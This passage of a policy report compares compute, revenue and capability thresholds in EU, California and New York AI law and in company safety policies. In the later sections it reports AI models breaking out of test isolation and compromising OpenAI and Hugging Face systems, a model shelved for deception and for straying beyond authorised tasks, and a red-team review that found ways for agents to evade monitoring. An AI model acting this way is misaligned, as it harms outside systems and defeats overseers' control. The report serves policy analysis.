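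The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria include the quality of the training data, test results and the number of users, according to *Legal Considerations*.

California's threshold is ten times as high, and nobody there has a similar power. *California SB 53* (2025), as copied in AGORA's database of AI legislation, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. The revenue test in the statute only decides who has these extra duties, although *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington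 think tank CSIS, treats it as a condition of any coverage.

New York originally defined large developers by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment replaced this definition with California's revenue test. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement text, introduced as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), exempts academic research at the state's universities.

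The next table applies the rules to four imaginary developers, each of which offers its only model in Europe and both states.

| Developer | EU | California and New York | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology laboratory with a specialised model, 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up with $80 million in revenue and $300 million in research spending, 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Upper tier | Not covered | Not covered |
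| Research company with no revenue and $2 billion in research spending, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Upper tier | Lower tier | Covered |
| AI company with $5 billion in revenue, 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Upper tier | Not covered | Covered |

The state laws do not cover the last company at all, despite its size, because it trained its model with less compute. They put the research company in the lower tier because it has nothing to sell yet.

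None of the four rules covers the biology laboratory. Its model used too little compute for the American rules or the EU's upper tier. It exceeds the EU's 10^23 mark but is too specialised to count as a general-purpose model, so the lower-tier duties don't apply and the Commission cannot designate it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 would have covered this model, because it had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and none of the four rules has an equivalent threshold.

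CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The three largest were Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. By Epoch's count, the EU's upper tier would contain about six times as many models as the state laws cover. Epoch's figures are outside estimates, so the true number above 10^26 could be higher.

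### When the duties begin

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. Providers allocate compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run. It treats that run as the start of the model's lifecycle and expects providers to keep assessing risk from then on. The research exemption affects how much of this the Commission can enforce before release, and it is also at issue in the cases of the escaped agents.

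Under the guidelines, a model that a company doesn't sell still counts as being on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to serving customers or that affect people's rights. An unreleased model used only for research may fall outside the Act.

The compliance deadline also depends on when a model was released. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, while the duties applied immediately to models released later. The Commission could not impose fines for the first year.

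In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but its report on the model is due only when it gives outsiders access. Large developers must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

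New York's law has the earliest firm deadline. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before developing a frontier model in the state. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, unless the state office asks for more. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. Over a year, that is less than 0.1% of revenue even for the smallest company in the upper tier.

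### Counting the compute

One of the two ways the Commission accepts for estimating training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (the short pieces of text it trains on), and then by six. By this method, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other method calculates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the developer achieves. If 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second run at 40% of that speed for 35 days, the total is again about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A regulator with both the model's design and the chip billing records could check one figure against the other.

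Estimates may be off by up to 30%. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may actually have used 1.04 × 10^25 and belong in the upper tier. Compute thresholds therefore have an uncertainty gap too, but a far narrower one than in the earlier laboratory trial example.

That precision is the main argument for using compute as a first filter. *Legal Considerations* adds that compute is difficult to manipulate and tracks performance more closely than the number of parameters or the amount of data does. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present.

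The guidelines also exclude safety testing from the total, which is sensible because counting it would give a developer near the threshold a reason to test less. They exclude failed experiments too, even if the staff learned from them.

### Better training methods

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to produce the same ability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that needs C today will need only a threshold amount T after log(C/T) / log(r) years. For example, if an ability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, it will reach a threshold of 10^25 FLOP after log(10) / log(3), or about 2.1 years.

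The threefold rate is an assumption that matches the slow end of the range *The Closing Window* cites. At the fast end, a factor of 60, the same ability would fit under the threshold in less than seven months. The falling price of an AI model's answers does not establish the rate, because cheaper chips and more efficient ways of running a finished model also lower that price.

At the threefold rate, a limit of 10^25 FLOP set in 2023 would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 within three years to keep covering the same abilities. That is about four times the compute that the Commission considers typical for a one-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. A limit that low would cover many harmless models.

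The EU and California both intend the abilities their laws cover to change as the best models improve. The Commission says that "high-impact capabilities" means those of the most advanced models at the time, not a fixed level. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend how to keep the law's definitions focused on the frontier. If the best models use more compute each year, that is a reason to raise the compute thresholds in both laws.

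A rising threshold suits duties that help a government learn about new abilities, but it is poorly suited to protecting against known dangers. If a model trained today with 5 × 10^25 FLOP can help a novice make a pathogen, it will be no safer in two years, when ten other models can do the same. Yet raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP would move all of them to the lower tier unless the Commission designated them one by one.

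An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Legislators later replaced the performance test with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations* points out that this reversed the second test's effect. The performance test extended the bill to some models below the compute threshold, while the cost test excluded models above the threshold that cost $100 million or less to train.

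### Distillation and modified models

Distillation means training a small model on a large one's outputs. Developers use it to make models that are cheaper to run, and the small model can gain much of the large one's ability.

The Commission's guidelines count only part of the compute behind a model trained on another model's output. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, spends 2 × 10^24 generating private training text with it, and spends another 10^24 training a small model on that text. The small model's total is 3 × 10^24, because the guidelines count the compute used to generate the text but not the compute used to train the large model. The small model is therefore in the lower tier, regardless of how much capability it gained from the large one.

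Including the large model's compute would create the opposite problem by putting every distilled model in the upper tier, even weak ones that run on a phone. Compute cannot separate capable distilled models from weak ones, so the Commission would have to rely on its power to designate models.

California's definition of a frontier model mentions neither distillation nor generated data. The law encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models. An earlier version of New York's bill covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but the final text doesn't. CSIS thinks the clause was a response to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and notes that it would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways.

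Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute and the model is in the upper tier, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently this large.

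A proportional limit makes sense for changes in general ability, because the same amount of extra training takes more compute on a larger model. It is less suitable for safety. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, can remove protections built into a model, and the amount of compute used is a poor guide to whether this has happened.

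### Ability added at the time of use

A finished model can also do more if its user uses more compute on each answer, by having it reason for longer, try a problem many times or work with software tools. According to Ansari, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if the model uses more compute to answer. These figures are illustrative and were not measured.

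A user can raise the chance of getting a right answer by running a model repeatedly. If the model solves a problem in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 60 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. This helps only if the user can recognise the right answer, which is easy for a program that either runs or crashes but hard for advice that takes months to test.

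Neither the state laws nor the EU's threshold counts the compute customers use to run a model. Adding it would be difficult because the developer cannot know before release how long people will run the model. The EU can consider the resulting abilities when deciding whether to designate a model, but California and New York cannot.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned early on that laws based on scale would become outdated if pretraining, the long first stage of training on large amounts of data, stopped producing better models. He thought this might happen soon, but pretraining has kept producing gains. His objection that the EU regulates "models", while much of the risk may come from the systems built around them, has held up better.

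Ansari still considers training compute a useful pre-screen. Regulators can use it to decide which models to examine first, but a low figure is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Company size

Some of the danger from AI depends more on the company than on any one model. Thieves exploit a company's weak security, and its staff and chips will produce its next model as well as its current one. A rule that applied to companies would still cover a leading developer that learned to train models more efficiently. Revenue and research spending also appear in a company's accounts, so outsiders may be able to check them more easily than training compute.

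The American rules don't fully use these advantages because they also require a model above the compute threshold, so company size can only remove developers from the upper tier. A rule that covered developers meeting either test would include the AI company with $5 billion in revenue, but also large companies whose AI was harmless.

According to CSIS, a Michigan bill would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million in compute on a model and more than $100 million on all its models over the previous 12 months. The yearly total includes spending on the experiments that led to a cheap final training run, which a threshold for a single run would miss.

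Revenue thresholds are hard to avoid profitably. Suppose the upper-tier duties cost a developer $5 million a year and it keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. If it would otherwise have $520 million in revenue, staying at the $500 million limit would cost it $4 million in profit, $1 million less than complying. Above $525 million, avoidance costs more than the duties. A fast-growing AI company would go from $500 million to $525 million within weeks. California also adds together the revenue of companies under common control, so a developer cannot stay under the limit by splitting itself up.

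Revenue is a poor measure of danger, and tests based on it take effect late. The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not enter the upper tier until January 2028. Silicon Valley Bank's move to a higher tier was similarly delayed by several months because its tier depended on a four-quarter average of its assets. Anthropic's alternative test of research spending would catch many such companies sooner, since they usually spend heavily on research before they earn much.

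Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. They also replaced the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers with the yearly recommendations. According to the findings in SB 53, smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and more legislation may then be necessary. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, still lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in carrying out the law.

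### Too many models or too few

France and Germany have pressed the Commission to raise the 10^25 threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the classification. By April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to updating it, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

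The critics are right that compute thresholds increasingly capture ordinary models. A law with only one important threshold then imposes the full duties on companies well behind the frontier, and the regulator has to spread its staff across all of them. Companies can already contest a classification, but this helps only if the Commission can decide cases quickly, and each case also takes staff time.

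Governor Gavin Newsom made the opposite complaint when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, so it is open to the same objection. But its duties are much lighter, and most are meant to produce information rather than prevent harm directly.

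Both complaints can be true, since a threshold can include many harmless models and miss a few dangerous ones. Raising it would exclude more harmless models but also miss more dangerous ones. Anthropic's proposal combines the EU's lower compute threshold with a test of company size, which exempts small developers, even those with dangerous models. The company accepts that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense.

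### Looking for bunching

Epoch's counts give no evidence that AI developers keep training runs just below compute thresholds. Very large training runs are expensive and would be rare without any law, so the drop from about fifteen models to three above 10^26 FLOP does not by itself suggest avoidance. Bunching would show up as a spike just below the threshold, for example between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Outside estimates are too rough to place models in so narrow a range, and with so few models, two or three could fall there by chance.

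The rules are also recent. California's law has been in force for less than a year and New York's has not yet taken effect, so many of the models in the count predate both. Training runs planned before a law passed are not evidence of how developers respond to it.

Official records would be more precise, but the EU requires notifications only from providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, who must report their compute to two significant figures. A spike would form just below that threshold, where providers don't have to notify anyone. The Commission can get around this by requesting the technical documentation that other general-purpose models must have, but free open-source models below the threshold are exempt from that duty, so the records would still be incomplete.

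California has no such option, because SB 53 requires nothing of a developer that has never trained or started training a model above 10^26 operations. If several developers kept their training runs just below that threshold, the state might learn of it only from their announcements.

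## AI developers' capability thresholds in practice

Leading AI developers also sort their models by capability under their own policies, which run alongside the laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties and depends on the compute thresholds in the law, while the company's Preparedness Framework uses thresholds of dangerous capability. Anthropic also handles legal compliance in a separate document and revises its own policy as it sees fit.

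### From threshold to safeguards

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists features that the companies' policies share. These include tests designed to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities, set times for running them, and conditions for halting development. The table compares three of the policies.

| | Anthropic, 2024 to early 2026 | OpenAI, since April 2025 | Google DeepMind |
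|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A capability threshold, such as real help with a biological weapon | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A "Critical Capability Level" |
| Test | Full assessment of any notably more capable model, or after six months of improvements | Automated tests, then slower studies if needed | Early warning tests that aim to flag a model before it reaches the level |
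| Safeguards | The next AI Safety Level | For High, mainly before release; for Critical, during development too | Protection against theft, and a safety case before general release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | Company governance bodies |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. At all three companies, insiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

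Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help with making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could run the whole process of making one without human help. The framework covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

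OpenAI's testers try to match what a determined attacker could get out of the model. They use a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best tools available. The company still treats the result as a lower bound.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework commits the company to little because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The framework does call for a performance target for each safeguard, but OpenAI sets those targets itself.

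OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without similar ones. It would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model in these circumstances, whereas it had earlier ruled out anything above medium risk. The compute laws contain no such exception.

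### Anthropic's levels from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, which specify the precautions laboratories should take with each kind of pathogen. Unlike a laboratory, which usually knows which pathogen it has, a developer has to find out what its model can do. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell which safeguards models at those levels would need.

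The first version of the policy called for tests every three months and a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that the tests had to trigger a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra hardware.

Suppose training runs grow threefold in a year and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate it triples in six months, and a developer whose model has just passed its tests can go six months without reaching the dangerous level. If two years of progress happen in one, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and triples in three months. Tests every three months would still give warning in time. With tests every six months, the developer could pass the dangerous level before the next test, because effective compute would grow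 sixfold in about five months.

Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A more serious problem was that, in one area, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and it admitted that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. If the buffer is unknown, one model's passing result gives little assurance about the next model.

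Version 2 of the policy, from October 2024, lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not rush the tests. It also required a full assessment if effective compute had grown fourfold. In the fast example above, the compute trigger would bring the tests forward to just under four months.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better classifiers, and some other companies have since introduced similar ones. This is the best evidence that a voluntary threshold can change what a company does, although nobody knows what Anthropic would have built without it.

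Earlier the same month, Anthropic had amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The previous wording excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change may have been sensible, since insiders are hard to stop, but no regulator could ask why the company narrowed the standard just before having to meet it.

### The zone of ambiguity

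By 2026 Anthropic's models had entered the "zone of ambiguity" described earlier. They passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, because a model can answer questions about laboratory work without making a novice any better at it. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time it ended.

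A trial this slow can still justify moving a developer's models up a tier, but it comes too late to clear the newest one. Suppose a trial starts in January and reports in October, after the developer has released two stronger models. If the January model made novices more successful, the later models almost certainly do too, and the developer should keep its safeguards. If the January model gave no help, nobody can infer that the newest one gives none.

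Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research had the same problem. Once a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, the old policy required the company to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold. It added that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

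Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It replaced the threshold for an entry-level researcher with the next one up, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. GovAI notes that the promise to make the detailed case also lapsed. Congress had similarly raised the size threshold for banks as Silicon Valley Bank reached it, but Anthropic changed its own threshold. In exchange, the company promised regular public reports on risk.

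### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rewrite. First, it might be unable to meet the higher safety levels on its own. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Second, it argued that if a careful developer paused while its rivals carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic chose not to define ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that they would be easy to meet, because it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

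The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Threshold: a model could... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous |
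| Replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one | Apply similar safeguards to more uses, and advise governments on detection | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
| Commit sabotage while trusted with sensitive systems | Report on its abilities, its behaviour and how the company monitors it | Make a strong argument that it will not |
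| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue research on security, keep central logs, test the model's behaviour and get an outside review | Guard against leading states and the company's own staff, including its chief executive |

The last two columns are close in the first row and far apart in the fourth. Anthropic has therefore described its own timing gap for the most capable models, in which a model could cross the threshold and the safeguards the company considers necessary might never be put in place. It has promised to follow the stricter column only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

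The thresholds have kept changing since February. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons at first required damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.4 lowers this to damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but it may also make the threshold harder to reach by adding a requirement that the model be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

A model now meets the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress reaches twice the fastest rate Anthropic had seen over at least three generations of models, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. If effective compute ordinarily grows ninefold in a year, doubled progress means 81-fold growth, not 18-fold, because two years of growth happen in one. The models produced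 in such a year would already exist by the time anyone could observe it, but Anthropic would also act if it expected one.

Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy in under three years, five of them in 2026. Frequent revision lets the company correct mistakes faster than a legislature could, but it leaves outsiders with little they can hold the company to.

### How outsiders judged it

The two researchers who assessed the rewrite for GovAI at first reacted badly to it, because the old policy had implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low and the new one did not. They thought this made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that others would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause.

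Their view improved when they looked more closely. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and an escape clause had always allowed the company to lower its safeguards if rivals did not match them. They preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. These cover released models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, including those that do large-scale research on their own.

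Readers of the reports still have to trust the company. The February policy required an outside review only if a model met the research threshold and Anthropic had removed a significant part of the report. In April the company let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to govern it, request a review and approve the reviewers. GovAI's researchers thought that Anthropic could have gone further without much added burden, for example by requiring its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability.

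They also point out that the old tiers discouraged honesty. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold could force a company to stop work, the company has a reason to keep finding that the model falls just short. This incentive is like the notch at a compute threshold, except that the developer can stay below the threshold by interpreting an ambiguous test in its own favour rather than by shrinking its training run.

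### Break-ins during safety tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls isolating them during an internal cybersecurity test. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

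Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype that refused fewer cyber requests than usual. The testers had also left out the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' full ability.

Capability thresholds depend on this kind of test. A developer may underestimate a model's capabilities if it tests the model with safeguards on, but turning them off means running a dangerous model with less protection than any customer's copy has. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident, but this offers little reassurance because the testers had deliberately removed some of them.

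Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In its September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company said it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt to hide their actions. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

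These break-ins happened during testing, when a company may not yet have decided whether to release a model, so safeguards that start at release could not have stopped them. But OpenAI's framework requires some security controls during development once a model reaches High, so the failure there was partly in the controls. Anthropic's policy has a different weakness, because none of its four thresholds concerns cyberattacks. According to GovAI, earlier versions listed cyber operations as an ability under assessment, and the February rewrite removed the reference.

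### The pause and the shelved model

OpenAI was also developing a stronger model, Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. The table lists OpenAI's decisions in August and September. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and pauses Astra work that does not meet new security rules |
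| 18 August | Reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Classes Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 28 September | Confirms that it will not release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the delay may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risk. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company reached its conclusion on Astra the night before it announced the pause. Like Anthropic in May 2025, OpenAI acted on suspicion instead of waiting for proof.

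The uncertainty then cleared up much faster than it had in biology. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model broke out of a hardened browser's protective isolation and ran commands on the computer. The model also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control. A working attack proves that a model has the ability, and testers can see within hours or days whether an attack works. By contrast, testing whether a model helps novices in a laboratory takes months and ends in a comparison of success rates. The zone of ambiguity is therefore likely to be much narrower for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, at least for showing that a model has crossed the threshold.

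The evidence that the safeguards were good enough was less decisive. In tests using prompts designed to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of at least one getting past the refusals. They would still have to get past OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring, so the overall risk is lower. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

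Under its framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its new rules and let the rest continue. Whether this followed the framework depends on whether the new rules amounted to a Critical standard, and OpenAI was the only judge of that.

OpenAI had also promised in the framework to update it before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the revision as future work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported the next day that a new version was in preparation. OpenAI had known since at least April 2025 that it would need this standard, but it wrote much of it in August 2026, when the model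 was already in its research clusters.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of its safety standard. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI therefore withheld the model because of how it behaved, whereas capability thresholds sort models by what they can do. Developers can use a threshold to decide which models need proof of good behaviour, but they need other evidence to show that a model behaves well. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

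OpenAI has since moved more of its requirements ahead of release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as a distant goal. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out protections for each stage, starting with isolated environments during research. OpenAI also wants to set shared standards with other developers, including standards for when development should slow or stop.

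### Watching models inside the company

Monitoring is meant to catch a dangerous model that gets past the other controls. In August OpenAI wrote that its monitoring had focused on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, but had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Its new system checks a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are expected to stop the run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it monitors.

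Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the older system for three weeks. METR's October report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found several ways for an AI agent to avoid monitoring. It also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the review began.

That is less flattering than OpenAI's account in August. Both could be true if OpenAI monitored some runs by other means, but a reader of the company's announcement would not have expected outsiders to find such a large gap. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models.

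Even full coverage may work less well on later models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that overseeing frontier models is getting harder as they become more capable. A developer that relied on monitoring to justify releasing one model therefore cannot assume that the same monitoring will be good enough for the next.

### What companies' own records can show

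Nearly all of this history comes from the companies. Their records are good evidence of what they promised and when they changed those promises, because anyone can compare the published versions. Admissions against their interest, such as the missing safety buffer and the incomplete monitoring, are also fairly believable.

The records are much weaker evidence of whether a model was below a threshold. Outsiders hear when a company moves a model up a tier, but they seldom see enough to check the models it doesn't move. The private auditors in Gujarat missed most of the plants that broke the pollution limit, and an AI developer that tests its own models has at least as strong a conflict of interest. METR's finding suggests that some problems will be found only when a company gives outsiders access.

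Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved models up a tier while still unsure whether they belonged there, which is evidence against the most cynical view of these policies. In both cases the company could build the extra safeguards itself without holding the model back for long. Anthropic described the burden of ASL-3 as reasonable, and 25 days passed between OpenAI's warning about Astra and its judgement that the model was safe enough to release. When Anthropic concluded that the safeguards for higher levels might not be achievable, it rewrote the policy before any model reached those levels. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but their behaviour fits the theory of notches, which predicts that the temptation to avoid a threshold grows with the burden of crossing it.

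### Capability compared with compute

Capability thresholds can cover models that compute thresholds miss. A small model trained on a large one's answers may fall far below 10^25 FLOP, but OpenAI's framework covers it if its abilities prove unexpectedly strong. Testing models with the best available tools can also detect abilities that users add after training, which none of the compute thresholds take into account.

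These benefits are limited to companies that have a policy, and to the dangers those companies have chosen to list. The small laboratory's dangerous biology model would exceed a sensible capability threshold, but if the laboratory has never adopted one, the model gets no more oversight than the compute laws provide.

Compute thresholds can trigger safeguards earlier than capability thresholds. A developer knows how much compute it will use before training starts, so it could have isolation and monitoring ready on the first day. Capability tests come later, and the incidents of 2026 happened during such tests. OpenAI plans to test unfinished models if it forecasts a severe risk during development. This shortens the delay but makes safety depend on the forecast.

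Measurements of capability are also more uncertain than measurements of training compute. A compute estimate may be off by 30%, whereas Anthropic could not tell after a long laboratory trial whether its models had crossed the capability threshold for biology.

Avoidance is also harder to detect with capability thresholds than with compute thresholds. A developer can escape a capability threshold by testing half-heartedly, interpreting a doubtful result generously or redefining the threshold, and none of these produces a spike in any statistics. Chip billing records could expose understated compute, but there is no equivalent for capability unless somebody outside the company has tested the model.

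## Proposals for the steps between tiers

Current laws and company policies leave all four kinds of gap at least partly open. During 2026, company leaders, researchers and legislators proposed ways to narrow them. The table groups the main proposals by the problem they address and shows how far anyone has tried them.

| Problem | Proposal | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A warning line below the threshold | In some developers' own policies |
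| Timing | A wait before a new model helps to build the next | Anthropic announced a 14-day version in November 2026 |
| Timing | Proof of safeguards before each shared threshold | Not yet |
| Uncertainty | Burden of proof on the developer | In the EU, for providers that contest a classification |
| Uncertainty | Evaluators inside companies | Short pilots in 2026; routine in banking and nuclear power |
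| Coverage | Basic duties for all large developers | Partly, in California |
| Coverage | A government hazard scale | For nuclear sites and biology laboratories |
| Avoidance | Averages instead of single readings | In banking |
| Avoidance | Power to designate a model below the threshold | In EU law |
| Avoidance | Unannounced checks | In food, drug and nuclear inspection |
| Conduct | Lighter checks after a good record | In a Chinese energy-efficiency programme |

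### A warning line below the threshold

A warning line is a value set below the threshold. When a model reaches it, the developer has to start preparing, for example by booking outside testers and ordering security equipment.

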